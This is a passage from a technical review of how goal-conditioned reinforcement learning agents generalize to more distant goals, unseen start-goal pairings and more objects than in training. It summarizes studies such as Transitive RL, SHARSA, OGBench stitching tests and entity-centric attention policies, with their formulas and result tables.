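The sum in brackets is a geometric series. For η below 1/2 it equals 1/(1 − 2η), so

Reach = 1 + η/(1 − 2η).

With η = 0.1, Reach is 1.125, barely above the value of 1 for an agent that always fails beyond its training distance. With η = 0.4, it is 3. At η = 1/2 or above, Reach is infinite because each doubling of distance adds a range twice as long as the previous one, while success falls by half or less.

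An agent with infinite Reach can still fail often on distant goals. With η = 0.8, it succeeds 51% of the time at 8 times the training distance and about 11% at 1,024 times. With η = 0.5, Reach is still infinite, but success at 1,024 times the training distance is 0.1%. A 90% success rate at that distance would require an η of about 0.99.

### Tests in a maze

Myers and colleagues first tested the theory in a small maze without a neural network. They recorded 3,000 random walks of 50 steps each. Only 14% of all start-goal pairs occurred within a walk, so most were new. One agent used the average travel times from the walks as its distances, and its success fell as goals got farther away. A second agent applied path relaxation to the same travel times until they stopped changing, and its success hardly fell. Giving it waypoints didn't help, as the theory predicts. Path relaxation here is close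 to running Dijkstra's algorithm on the data, so the result is no surprise, but it shows that short trips can contain all the information needed for long ones.

They then trained neural networks in the same maze with contrastive learning, which teaches a network to distinguish states and actions that led to a given later state from those that did not. An ordinary network that takes the state and goal together had the lowest η of the trained networks. Networks that represent the state and goal as points in a space and measure the straight-line distance between them had an η of about 0.5. The quasimetric network reached about 0.8. The straight-line version is not a quasimetric because separate networks place states and goals. A waypoint can therefore have one position as a goal and another as a starting state, so the triangle inequality can fail.

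Networks with a higher η also gained less from waypoints, which supports the link between horizon generalization and planning invariance. Myers and colleagues write on their project page that planning invariance is necessary for horizon generalization but not sufficient. A random policy, for example, is perfectly invariant to planning because it ignores both goals and waypoints, but it often fails to reach even nearby goals, so it has no success to extend to farther ones.

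### Tests on simulated walking robots

The next test used a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", with eight joints to control. All methods trained on goals at most 10 metres from the start, and the test goals were up to 30 metres away. Both the training method and the network architecture affected how much success declined with distance, but no method generalized perfectly.

Myers and colleagues repeated the comparison with the ant in an S-shaped corridor and with a simulated humanoid, again training on goals within 10 metres. The table shows η for three doublings.

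| Robot and network | 5 to 10 m | 15 to 30 m | 25 to 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in maze, quasimetric | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Ant in maze, straight-line distance | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Humanoid, quasimetric | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| Humanoid, straight-line distance | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.16 |

Goals 5 and 10 metres away are both within the training range, so the perfect scores there are not evidence of generalization. On goals beyond that range, the quasimetric network did much better with the ant and slightly better with the humanoid.

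The table also shows that η is not constant, although the formula for Reach assumes it is. The ant's success rate at 50 metres was only a quarter of its rate at 25 metres, and therefore at most 25%. If its η had stayed at 0.93 from 10 metres on, it would have succeeded about 84% of the time at 50 metres. Extrapolating from an η measured just outside the training range can therefore badly overestimate how well an agent will do farther out.

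Other methods show a similar decline. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) placed goals at increasing distances along the shortest path through several mazes. Success dropped past a certain distance for every method, and in the largest maze none reached the farthest goals. Success declined most slowly for the paper's own method, which trains the network's internal features to predict later ones.

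*Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) also found that success fell steadily with distance for all methods, and that results varied more between training runs for distant goals. But distance is only part of the explanation, because outcomes differed between goals at similar distances. For some, the policy led the agent to the goal from most starting points, and for others it led the agent somewhere else and kept it there. An average such as η does not show these differences.

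### Long tasks without new goals

An agent may fail to reach a distant goal simply because getting there takes many steps, even if it has trained on goals that far away. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing goals that might have required generalization beyond the training data. They also gave the agents exact states instead of images and up to a billion recorded steps per task, about 1,000 times the usual amount. The tasks were to steer a humanoid through a giant maze, rearrange up to eight cubes, and solve two versions of the puzzle Lights Out, in which pressing a button also switches its neighbors.

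Four standard offline methods failed to master these tasks, and none succeeded with the eight cubes. Enlarging one method's networks 35-fold, to 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but did not solve the problem. The same methods could solve versions with fewer objects when trained on data from the same kind of scripted policy, so the data probably did not cause the failures.

Temporal-difference learning should in theory handle distant goals well, since it builds their values from the values of nearer ones. Myers and colleagues expect it to generalize over the horizon when it has a table of values and enough data. But each update copies an estimate that is already slightly wrong, and these errors add up over a long trip. Park and colleagues showed this in a simulated combination lock with up to 4,096 positions, where one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends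 it back to the start. They compared learning from the estimate one step ahead with learning from the estimate 64 steps ahead, which chains together 1/64 as many estimates. Both versions matched their immediate training targets about equally well, but the one-step version was much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the end.

Shortening the chain helped on the robot tasks too. The table gives success rates with a billion steps of data.

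| Method | Puzzle, 20 buttons | Puzzle, 24 buttons | Eight cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloning with learned waypoints | 5% | 4% | 27% |
| One-step value learning | 16% | 16% | 0% |
| Multi-step value learning | 71% | 36% | 0% |
| SHARSA (multi-step values and waypoints) | 96% | 71% | 21% |

Looking several steps ahead helped most on the puzzles, and waypoints were essential for the cubes. SHARSA, which Park and colleagues introduced in the same study, does both. It proposes several waypoints, picks the one with the highest estimated value and uses a cloned policy to reach it. No method mastered all the tasks.

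An agent's success rate can drop on distant goals partly because it fails to generalize and partly because it would make errors at that distance even if it had trained there. Myers and colleagues did not compare their agents with ones trained on the full range of distances, so we cannot tell how much each cause contributed to the drops they measured.

### Learning long distances from short ones

The triangle inequality can also serve as a training rule, which addresses the build-up of errors directly. Because of discounting, adding distances in a deterministic environment means multiplying values:

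*V*(*s*,*g*) ≥ *V*(*s*,*w*) × *V*(*w*,*g*).

*Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to raise *V*(*s*,*g*) toward the largest product *V*(*s*,*w*)*V*(*w*,*g*) it can find, where *w* is a waypoint between *s* and *g*. If the waypoint is near the middle, each update joins two halves of a trip, so a trip of 4,096 steps needs only 12 rounds of joining instead of 4,096 successive one-step updates.

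Choosing the waypoint is difficult because a search over all states tends to find one whose value is overestimated, and the error then spreads. Transitive RL therefore uses only waypoints from the same recorded trajectory, replaces the strict maximum with a softer one, and gives more weight to short segments because the long ones depend on them. Using random waypoints instead made the results much worse.

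With the same billion-step datasets, Transitive RL solved 97% of trials on the 20-button puzzle, compared with 19% for one-step learning and 47% for a method that learns the travel times in the recorded trajectories. On the 24-button puzzle, Transitive RL solved 51%, one-step learning 13% and the travel-time method 37%, though SHARSA had reached 71%. In the humanoid maze, Transitive RL and the travel-time method both solved 79%, and one-step learning solved 3%.

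An older method, whose quasimetric network guarantees that its distance estimates satisfy the triangle inequality, scored 3% in the humanoid maze and 0% on both puzzles. The guarantee makes the estimates consistent with one another, but they can still be wrong. Transitive RL, which does not enforce the inequality everywhere, did far better.

Other recent work tries to keep the guarantee and improve the training. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combines a quasimetric network with contrastive learning so that the network can learn shortest distances from imperfect data and in environments with random events, where the inequality-based update in Transitive RL is biased.

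Zheng and colleagues add multi-step learning. They train a network to make the distance from a state to a goal equal the time to a later state in the same trajectory plus the distance from that later state to the goal. They tested the method on tasks of up to 4,000 steps, including an ant maze 50% larger than any other in its benchmark, where the test trips were up to 1,000% longer than those in the data. It outperformed earlier offline methods, and on a real robot arm it completed sequences of tasks that the data contained only separately. Their theorem is weaker than the doubling proof. It guarantees only that the new policy is at least as good as the one that collected the data, and it assumes a table of values and data that cover every state and action.

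*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) divides each trajectory into halves, quarters and so on, and trains the values of the shortest pieces first because the values of longer pieces depend on them. This gives only the travel times of the recorded behavior, so the method needs a second training rule to find shorter routes that combine trajectories.

### What training on distant goals costs

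Engineers could instead put distant goals into the training data by drawing the relabeled goals from much later in each trajectory. However, this can make an agent worse at reaching nearby goals. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) found this effect in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, using simulated tasks with cubes and other objects. At test time, a perfect planner gave each policy waypoints a fixed short distance away, so every policy faced equally near goals. Cloned policies did much worse if they had trained on more distant goals. Policies trained with value estimates also did worse, but by less.

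They propose that agents fail on distant goals because such goals reveal little about what to do now. Suppose the people who recorded the data put three blocks in place in random order. A goal taken from shortly after the first move shows which block they moved first, which provides log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information about the action. A goal taken from the end shows all three blocks in place and gives no information about the order. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, this information never increases as the goal moves further into the future. A cloned policy that trains mostly on distant goals learns to rely on the current state and make little use of the goal. Measurements of how strongly each input affected the action showed this shift, even when the goal was near.

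Value estimates partly make up for the loss, because they indicate which actions bring the goal closer even if the recorded actions do not. The mix of distances in training also matters, and some policies trained on both near and distant goals still performed well. Zhou and colleagues also trained a policy only on short trips and used it as a teacher for a second policy trained on long trips. The second policy learned to match how the teacher's actions respond to small changes in the state. This improved results across 16 environments, most on tasks with several objects.

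## Start and goal never seen together

Suppose a robot arm has only pushed blocks from the front of the table to the left corner and from the back to the right corner, always through the center. The data contain both halves of a path from the front to the right corner, but no push that covers the whole path.

Stitching means solving such a task by joining pieces of behavior that appear only separately in the data. Ghugare framed it as a generalization problem, using an example with five states and two crossing paths like these.

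### Why relabeling never produces the pair

Hindsight relabeling picks a goal from later in the same trajectory. From these two kinds of push, it can produce only the following pairs:

| Block's position | Possible relabeled goals |
|---|---|
| Front | Center, left corner |
| Back | Center, right corner |
| Center | Left corner, right corner |

The training data never pairs the front with the right corner, and adding more pushes of the same two kinds would not change that. Behavior cloning minimizes the average of −log π(*a*|*s*,*g*) over the recorded actions and their relabeled goals. No term in this average combines the front with the right corner, so the network's output for that pair does not affect its training error.

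A cloned policy may still succeed by luck. Here every recorded push from the front heads for the center, so even a network that ignores the goal gets the first half right. Ghugare attributes the small amount of stitching that cloned policies showed to accidental regularities like this one.

To measure the problem, Ghugare imagines a pooled policy, which copies the recorded actions with no information about which kind of push each came from. At the center it goes left or right equally often, so half of its trips from the front finish in the right corner. By a classic theorem, the pooled policy visits every state as often as the original policies did on average. But it produces different start-goal pairs, a difference that earlier analyses of cloning had overlooked. The generalization gap is the difference between an agent's success on the pooled policy's pairs and its success on the pairs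 in the data.

Temporal-difference learning can estimate the value of the missing pair. If the center is one step from each corner and γ = 0.98, the network learns from pushes from the back that *V*(center, right corner) is 0.98. The algorithm can then pair a recorded step from the front to the center with the right corner, a goal from another trajectory. The update moves *V*(front, right corner) toward 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.96. An algorithm that took goals only from the same trajectory would never make this update.

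Researchers had used a popular set of mazes to test stitching, but Ghugare found that most of the start-goal pairs in the test were already in the training data. For a stricter test, he collected new data in the same mazes, keeping each data-collecting policy in its own region, and tested trips between regions. Two cloning methods did poorly on these trips. One of them, Decision Transformer, improved little with ten times as much data and not at all with extra layers.

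To fix this, Ghugare grouped nearby states and swapped goals within the groups. If a recorded step from the front has the center as its goal, the program looks for another trajectory that passes near the center and takes a later state from it, such as the right corner, as the new goal. The recorded action is still correct. This improved one cloning method on five of six mazes. However, swapping goals requires a good measure of which states are close, and each swap adds only one join.

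### Longer chains in the OGBench mazes

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a standard benchmark for longer chains. Its stitching datasets for mazes contain trajectories of at most four cells, and the tests require joining up to eight trajectories. The same mazes also have datasets of long trajectories, so we can compare each method's results on the two kinds. The table shows success rates in the large maze for the four-legged ant and for a simple moving point.

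| Method | Ant, long | Ant, short | Point, long | Point, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 24% | 3% | 29% | 7% |
| Temporal-difference learning (GCIQL) | 34% | 7% | 34% | 31% |
| Contrastive learning | 83% | 11% | 39% | 0% |
| Quasimetric learning | 75% | 18% | 86% | 84% |
| Learned waypoints (HIQL) | 91% | 67% | 58% | 13% |

Contrastive learning did very well with the ant when the data contained long trips, but it lost most of that success with short ones. Temporal-difference learning, which should be able to combine short trips into longer ones, also failed with the ant. The quasimetric network lost almost none of its success with short trips when it only had to move a point.

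These tests don't isolate the effect of a new pairing. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025) points out that the goal in the giant maze can be up to 30 cells from the start, so it is also much farther away than any goal in training. One of the soccer tasks in OGBench depends less on distance. Some training trajectories show the ant walking without the ball and others show it dribbling, and the test requires both. Behavior cloning did best on this task, with a success rate of only 24%.

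Waypoints often help, because each one can form a familiar pair with the current state. In *MSPR* (2026), HIQL averaged 87% on stitching tasks with exact states, while the best method without waypoints averaged 61%. *LeCompass* (2026) took the start and the goal from different recordings of a block-pushing task. Aiming directly at the final goal succeeded 2.9% of the time, and choosing intermediate targets from the current state raised this to 63.7%. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports good results from generated waypoints on several stitching tasks but does not present them as a replacement for temporal-difference learning in every setting. Even with waypoints, HIQL reached only 2% on OGBench's giant ant maze with short trajectories.

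### Moving boxes on a grid

In the crossing example, both pushes pass through exactly the same point. This rarely happens in practice, because a robot's state has many more than three dimensions and paths cross less often as dimensions are added. An ant walking on a sheet of paper often crosses its own path, but a fly in a room rarely does. When paths don't cross, temporal-difference learning works only if the network gives similar values to similar states. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, tested how much of stitching comes from the learning rule and how much from the network.

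The test environment is a grid on which an agent carries boxes to target positions. The agent can move in four directions, pick up a box or put one down, and it can't get stuck because there are no walls. The states are discrete, so one can check whether the agent has been in exactly the same state before. There are still many states, as three boxes can be arranged on a 4×4 grid in 560 ways and eight boxes on a 5×5 grid in more than a million.

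Bortkiewicz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of stitching. In exact stitching, the data contain a trajectory from the start to some waypoint and another from that waypoint to the goal. In generalized stitching, no shared waypoint connects the start to the goal, so the network has to bridge a gap between similar states.

The Quarters test is meant to test exact stitching. In training, all boxes start in one quarter of the grid, and the agent has to move them to a neighboring quarter. In the test, it has to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which it can do with two moves between neighboring quarters like those in training. The Few-to-Many test is meant to test generalized stitching. In training, some boxes are already on their targets and the agent has to move only the rest, but in the test it has to move them all. The number of boxes on the grid stays the same, so the test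 doesn't require a network built for varying object counts.

A test is closed if every solution stays among states that occurred in training, and open if efficient solutions are likely to pass through new states. In an open test, the agent may fail because a state is unfamiliar, even if it could have handled the new pairing of start and goal. Few-to-Many is closed because the agent's state shows where the boxes are but not where they belong. Quarters is open when there are several boxes.

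The experiments compared temporal-difference learning with Monte Carlo learning, which estimates a value from what happened later in the trajectory rather than from other estimates. Contrastive learning is a Monte Carlo method. The deep Q-network and C-learning, which trains a classifier to recognize future states, were each tested with both kinds of learning. All agents collected their own data, 500 million steps in total. The gap in the table is the difference between success on the training task and success on the test task.

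| Method | Quarters, one box | Quarters, four boxes | Few-to-Many, three boxes (one in place) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network, temporal-difference | Near-perfect | 0% | Almost no gap |
| Deep Q-network, Monte Carlo | Not tested | Not tested | Low success |
| C-learning, temporal-difference | Not tested | Not tested | Small gap |
| C-learning, Monte Carlo | Large gap | Near 0% | Small gap |
| Contrastive learning, Monte Carlo | Large gap | Near 0% | Small gap |

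Bortkiewicz and colleagues conclude that temporal-difference learning is neither necessary nor sufficient for stitching. They found it insufficient in Quarters, where the Q-network got steadily worse as they added boxes. It often carried one box toward the goal quarter too early, which left the boxes in an arrangement that had never occurred in training.

The risk of meeting unfamiliar states grows quickly with the number of boxes. If the boxes in training are always within two neighboring quarters of the 6×6 grid, a single box still visits all 36 squares, so the one-box test has essentially no unfamiliar states. With four boxes, training can cover only 11,736 of the 58,905 possible arrangements, or about 20%. The one-box test is the cleanest test of a new pairing of start and goal, and temporal-difference learning clearly beat the Monte Carlo methods on it. Its failure with four boxes may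 have more to do with unfamiliar states than with the new pairing.

Few-to-Many provides evidence that temporal-difference learning is not necessary, because contrastive learning did well even when training required moving only three of four boxes. The Monte Carlo Q-network did badly, but Bortkiewicz and colleagues think this was because it explored poorly.

It's debatable whether Few-to-Many tests generalized stitching. Suppose the boxes stand on squares A, B and C and belong on D, E and F. Training includes tasks that go from A, B, C to A, D, E, because one box is already in place. It also includes the last part of tasks that end at D, E, F, when two boxes are in place and the third is still on A. These two parts meet at A, D, E, as in exact stitching. The agent could also have produced the supposedly new start-goal pairs during training by mistakenly moving a correctly placed box, and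 relabeling would have turned those attempts into successes. The test shows that Monte Carlo methods can handle new tasks among familiar states, but it's weaker evidence that they can bridge a gap between waypoints.

### Network size and quasimetrics

Bortkiewicz and colleagues then enlarged the value network from two hidden layers of 256 units to eight hidden layers of 1,024 units. Success on the test tasks rose most for contrastive learning, the Monte Carlo Q-network and the temporal-difference version of C-learning. The larger network reduced the gap between training and test for both Monte Carlo and temporal-difference learning, and this effect was bigger than the difference between the two methods. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version, *Is Temporal-Difference Learning the Only Path to Stitching in RL?*, is more cautious, reporting that temporal-difference learning keeps a slight advantage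 that narrows as networks grow.

Bortkiewicz and colleagues compared network sizes only on Few-to-Many, so their results don't show whether a larger network would solve Quarters with four boxes. Larger networks also don't help every method. Bortkiewicz and colleagues enlarged value networks for agents that gathered their own data, but extra layers did not improve Ghugare's Decision Transformer, a cloned policy trained offline.

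Replacing the straight-line distance in contrastive learning with a quasimetric, which can differ between going and returning, slowed learning, lowered success and widened the gap on 5×5 and 6×6 grids with three boxes. Bortkiewicz and colleagues suggest that a quasimetric is an unnecessary complication on a grid where both directions always take the same number of steps. This can't be the whole explanation, because going and returning also take about equally long in OGBench's point maze, where quasimetric learning was the best method. The two quasimetric methods also train differently, so the training rule may matter as much as the form of the distance.

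### Features that predict the future

Lawson's earlier paper, *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, improves stitching without temporal-difference learning or new goals. One part of the network turns each state into a list of features. A second part uses the current features and action to predict the features of a later state in the same trajectory. The prediction distance is random and averages 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps for γ = 0.99. The policy trains at the same time by ordinary cloning, using the same features for the state and the goal.

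In the crossing example, the center comes shortly before the right corner, so the two should get similar features. From the front, a policy would then respond to the right corner much as it does to the center, a familiar goal, and push the block toward the center. This is a learned form of planning invariance.

Contrastive learning, however, pushes apart the features of randomly paired states. The front and the right corner can be paired only at random, so training makes them look unrelated. This may be why contrastive learning did badly on Quarters even with one box.

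Across eight OGBench tasks, seven of them stitching tasks, predicting later features raised the average success rate of cloning from 26% to 35%. A version that learned its features by temporal-difference learning reached 32%, and contrastive features reached 27%. Predicting only the next state gave no improvement over plain cloning, so predicting far ahead seems to be essential. Most of the gain came on tasks with exact states, where success rose from 21% to 33%. On tasks with images, it rose from 34% to 37%. The comparison slightly favors the new method, because its results use the best of four settings for each task, while plain cloning has no equivalent setting to tune.

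### Imagined goals

In October 2026, Lawson and colleagues took a more direct approach and generated the missing pairs. Their method uses a geometric horizon model, which takes a state and an action and returns one possible later state. The probability that this state is *k* steps ahead is (1 − γ)γ^(*k*−1), so nearer states are more likely. The model doesn't predict the steps in between, which avoids the errors that accumulate when a model predicts one step at a time.

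Its basic training rule is a form of temporal-difference learning. For a recorded step from *s* to *s*′, it works in effect like this:

1. With probability 1 − γ, the outcome that the model should learn to return is *s*′.
2. Otherwise, it is an outcome that the model itself generates from *s*′ and the next action.

The model has learned from both kinds of push, so its outcomes from the center include both corners. When training reaches the step from the front to the center, the right corner can become an outcome for the front too. This can happen at a single crossing point only if the next action is drawn from all the actions recorded there. In the mazes, Lawson and colleagues use the next action from the same trajectory, so in principle two paths have to share a short stretch before their outcomes mix.

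Over long distances, the basic rule builds too many estimates on top of one another. The full method therefore also trains on real later states from the same trajectory, and has the model continue from one of those instead of from the next state. In the state-based mazes, the real states were about 100 steps ahead on average, and the finished model predicted about 500 steps ahead.

The policy then trains by behavior cloning. Half the goals in each batch are real later states and half are imagined. One of the new examples combines the front, the right corner and the recorded push toward the center, a combination the original data lacked. Lawson and colleagues prove that with a perfect model and only imagined goals, training this way is equivalent to behavior cloning that weights each recorded action by its value for reaching the goal. The method therefore gets some of the benefit of reinforcement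 learning, although the policy only copies actions.

The first test was moving a point through four mazes, including one with teleporters that send the agent to a random exit. The table shows success rates over three training runs.

| Goals used for cloning | Medium | Large | Giant | Teleport | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded goals only | 55% | 26% | 0% | 44% | 31% |
| With Monte Carlo imagined goals | 70% | 28% | 0% | 48% | 37% |
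| With imagined goals from the basic rule | 96% | 40% | 0% | 45% | 45% |
| With imagined goals from the full method | 99% | 97% | 54% | 66% | 79% |

Ghugare's clustering averaged 50% on the same mazes. Quasimetric learning averaged 58%. It matched the full method in the giant maze but reached only 2% with teleporters.

In two ant mazes with image observations, imagined goals raised the average success of a cloned policy that works from compressed images from 29% to 56%. The standard cloned policy reached 45%, so the gain over ordinary cloning was 11 points rather than 27. Contrastive learning also reached 56%, and HIQL reached 69%. Monte Carlo imagined goals alone raised success from 29% to 40%, which suggests that part of the gain did not come from stitching.

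The manipulation tests were harder. Each training trajectory contained a single action, such as moving one cube or pressing one button, and the tests required several in a row. Imagined goals raised average success from 13% to 52%, above the 44% that plain cloning achieved after training on longer sequences. However, success with three cubes was only 31%, and the policies received a precise description of the goal, which a real robot might not have.

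### Whether stitching needs temporal-difference learning

Lawson and colleagues call temporal-difference learning crucial for generalization, while Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that agents could stitch without it. The findings are compatible because the networks have different functions. A value network accepts any state and goal as input, so its estimate for a new pair may be good even if training never covered that pair. An outcome model trained by Monte Carlo learns to reproduce what followed in the same trajectory. The more accurate it becomes, the more reliably it omits the right corner from the outcomes it predicts for a block at the front.

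The 2026 results limit how far the grid findings extend. In the point mazes, contrastive learning averaged only 4%. Adding imagined goals from the full method to the training of its value network raised the average to 36%, while adding Monte Carlo imagined goals gave 2%. Monte Carlo value learning therefore hardly stitched there, and the improvement came from temporal-difference learning. In the ant mazes with images, contrastive learning already reached 56%, and imagined goals added only five points. The 2025 features also outperformed their temporal-difference counterpart on average, so even offline, how much temporal-difference learning helps depends on the task and on what the network has to learn.

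## More objects than in training

A new position for a block still fits into the two coordinates that the network expects. A goal for an extra block does not.

### Why an ordinary network cannot take a fourth block

An ordinary network multiplies each number in its input by its own set of weights, so the length of the input is fixed before training. With three blocks, the input might consist of the gripper's position, three block positions and three targets. A fourth block adds four more coordinates, and the network has no weights for them.

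*Policy Architectures for Compositional Generalization in Control* (Zhou, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual workaround, which is to give the network spare input slots and fill them with zeros during training. The network then accepts extra blocks but has learned nothing about them. Training changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so a weight whose input is always zero keeps its random starting value. When a real fourth block fills the slot, these random weights disturb every action. In the paper's tests, an ordinary network that had learned to flip three switches failed completely with more than three, and it never learned to push three cubes.

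A fixed-length input also makes the network learn the same task many times. Six blocks can go into six slots in 720 orders, and the network has to learn that all of them describe the same scene. Zhou and colleagues prove that the best policy doesn't depend on the order of the blocks if the reward and the physics don't, so building this symmetry into the network doesn't rule out the best policy.

### Networks that take a set of objects

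Deep Sets, a design from 2017, applies one small network φ to each object in turn. The input *y*ᵢ combines the gripper's state with the position and target of object *i*. The design adds up the results, and a second network ρ turns the sum into an action:

action = ρ(φ(*y*₁) + φ(*y*₂) + … + φ(*y*ₙ)).

A fourth block needs no new weights because φ is the same for every object, and the sum is the same in any order.

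Attention lets the objects affect one another before this final step. For each object *i*, the network calculates how relevant every object *j* is, turns the results into positive weights *w*ᵢⱼ that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the objects' features *v*ⱼ:

*z*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ₁*v*₁ + *w*ᵢ₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ᵢₙ*v*ₙ.

The new description *z*ᵢ of a block can then reflect, for example, that another block stands in its way.

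Both designs accept any number of objects, but they may handle the extra ones badly. In Deep Sets, six objects can produce a sum twice as large as three, and ρ was not trained on sums that large. In attention, adding objects reduces the weight on each existing one. Suppose the most relevant block has a relevance of 8 and each of the others has a relevance of 1. Its share of the total is 80% with three blocks, 62% with six and 42% with twelve, so with twelve blocks the irrelevant ones supply more than half of the average.

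Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024), in *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, construct a function that ignores the order of the objects and is exactly right for one or two objects but wrong for more. In a simplified version, the correct value is the average of the objects' scores, while the faulty function adds only the two lowest scores and divides by the number of objects. For scores of 0.2 and 0.4, both give 0.3. If a third object has a score of 0.9, the correct value is 0.5 but the faulty function gives 0.2. Training on one or two objects cannot distinguish the two functions, just as training on goals above the starting point could not distinguish the correct rule from the faulty one in the point task.

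### Early tests with cubes and switches

Zhou and colleagues trained policies on three cubes or three switches and tested them on one to six. They compared these policies with a hand-built controller that handled one object at a time, using a separate trained policy for each kind of subtask. The policies that used Deep Sets or attention did about as well as the controller or better on most tests, and clearly better with six switches.

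Attention did poorly with only one object. Enlarging ρ in the Deep Sets policy raised success with three cubes, as in training, but lowered it with five or six. In the main pushing tests, Zhou and colleagues switched off collisions between cubes to make training easier. Switching them on lowered success by about 15% for all methods, and attention then often did better than Deep Sets.

In *Compositional Multi-Object Reinforcement Learning with Linear Relation Networks*, Mambelli, Träuble and colleagues (2022) added objects without adding goals. A simulated robot with three fingers had to push or lift one particular cube, and the other cubes were distractors. Their network compares each cube and each finger with the goal, adds up the comparisons and rescales the sum so that its values always have the same spread. After training with two distractors, the network's performance did not noticeably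 decline with up to nine.

When Mambelli and colleagues replaced the rescaling with a plain average, the agent still learned the training task but got worse as they added cubes. They suspect that adding cubes changed the spread of the averages. If the comparisons vary independently, averaging four times as many halves the spread, so the rest of the network receives weaker signals than it did in training.

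In the distractor task, the attention baseline failed completely with more than two extra cubes and also did badly with fewer cubes than in training. This seems to contradict the results of Zhou and colleagues, but they gave their network each cube together with its target. The distractor agent had to find the one cube whose label matched the goal, which is harder when attention is spread over more cubes.

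### From camera images to one action

An entity-centric policy receives the scene and the goal as sets of objects. In the 2022 studies, the simulator supplied the exact position of each object. The policy of Haramati and colleagues has to find the objects in camera images. It receives pictures of the current scene and of the desired one, each from two viewpoints, and works as follows:

1. An image model breaks each picture into 24 "particles", each with a position, a size and a few numbers describing the appearance of a small region. The model learned this by reconstructing pictures of random arm movements, without labels. A particle may correspond to a cube, to part of the arm or to nothing useful.
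2. Attention among the particles of the current scene allows the description of a cube to reflect the arm and the neighboring cubes.
3. Attention from the current particles to the goal particles brings in the targets. Nobody tells the network which cube belongs at which target, so it has to match them by features such as color.
4. After another round of attention within the current scene, a final attention step pools all the particles into one list of numbers.
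5. A small network turns this list into a movement of the gripper.

The agent learned by acting in a simulator, with hindsight relabeling. Its reward was the negative average distance between the cubes and their targets, which gives more guidance than a reward given only when the cubes reach them.

The quality of the particles limits how well the policy can perform. Haramati and colleagues also tried another image model, which divides a picture into ten "slots". It often put two cubes into the same slot, and the agent learned to push both of them to the midpoint between their targets. The agent's success rate was close to zero.

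### Whole-task success and per-object success

Haramati and colleagues trained the policy on three cubes and tested it on one to six. The table shows how often the policy placed every cube and the average share of cubes it placed.

| Cubes | All cubes placed | Share of cubes placed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 96.3% | 98.1% |
| 3 (training) | 83.8% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 72.3% | 91.2% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 87.6% |
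| 6 | 39.8% | 82.6% |

The middle column makes the decline look worse than it is. A policy that places each object successfully 95% of the time, independently of the others, completes the whole task 86% of the time with three objects (0.95³), 74% with six and 54% with twelve, although it handles every object equally well. A falling success rate on the whole task therefore doesn't by itself show that generalization has failed.

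Here the policy did get worse at placing individual cubes, with its failure rate per cube tripling from 5.8% to 17.4%. If it had kept placing each cube 94.2% of the time, it would have completed the six-cube task about 70% of the time. So about 14 points of the 44-point drop come from having more cubes to place, and the other 30 from placing each one less reliably. This split is approximate because it assumes that cubes fail independently. If they did, 32% of six-cube trials would fully succeed at 82.6% per cube, but 40% did, so failures tended to cluster in the same trials.

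Some of the 30 points may come from the difficulty of a crowded table rather than the unfamiliar number of cubes, but Haramati and colleagues did not train a policy on six cubes for comparison.

Haramati and colleagues compared policies trained on one, two and three cubes, measuring the distance between the worst-placed cube and its target. For a policy trained on two cubes, adding a third almost quadrupled this distance, from 0.024 to 0.091. For a policy trained on three, adding a fourth raised it only from 0.034 to 0.051. They think that three cubes get in each other's way more often, so the policy learns to deal with it. Mambelli and colleagues similarly found that a network that compares all pairs of objects generalized reliably only after training with at least two distractors.

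After training on a red, a green and a blue cube, the policy received a goal picture of three cubes in different colors and a table with twelve cubes, four of each color. It gathered the cubes around the target of the matching color. Haramati and colleagues show examples of this but give no success rate. The test increased the number of objects in the scene but kept the number of targets at three, as in training.

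### The linear error bound

Haramati and colleagues support their choice of attention with a theorem. It concerns the optimal value function *Q*\*, which gives the value of taking action *a* now and acting as well as possible afterward. The theorem assumes that, for any number *N* of objects,

*Q*\*(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, *a*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *v*\*(*s*ⱼ, *a*).

The score *v*\*(*s*ⱼ, *a*) depends on a single object and the action. The weights *w*ᵢⱼ come from comparing pairs of objects, and they are positive and add up to 1 for each *i*. The optimal value is thus a weighted average of single-object scores, the kind of quantity an attention layer computes.

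Now suppose that the learned value function has the same form, and that for every scene with up to *M* objects its values are within ε of the correct ones and its attention weights within δ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error with *M* + *k* objects is at most

3ε + δ × (3(*M* + *k*) + 2)/(1 − γ).

Each extra object adds 3δ/(1 − γ) to the bound, so it grows linearly. With γ = 0.98, as in the experiments, the largest possible value is 50. For five cubes and weights accurate to within 0.01, the second term is 8.5. If the weights are only accurate to within 0.06, the second term is 51, which exceeds the largest possible value and makes the bound uninformative.

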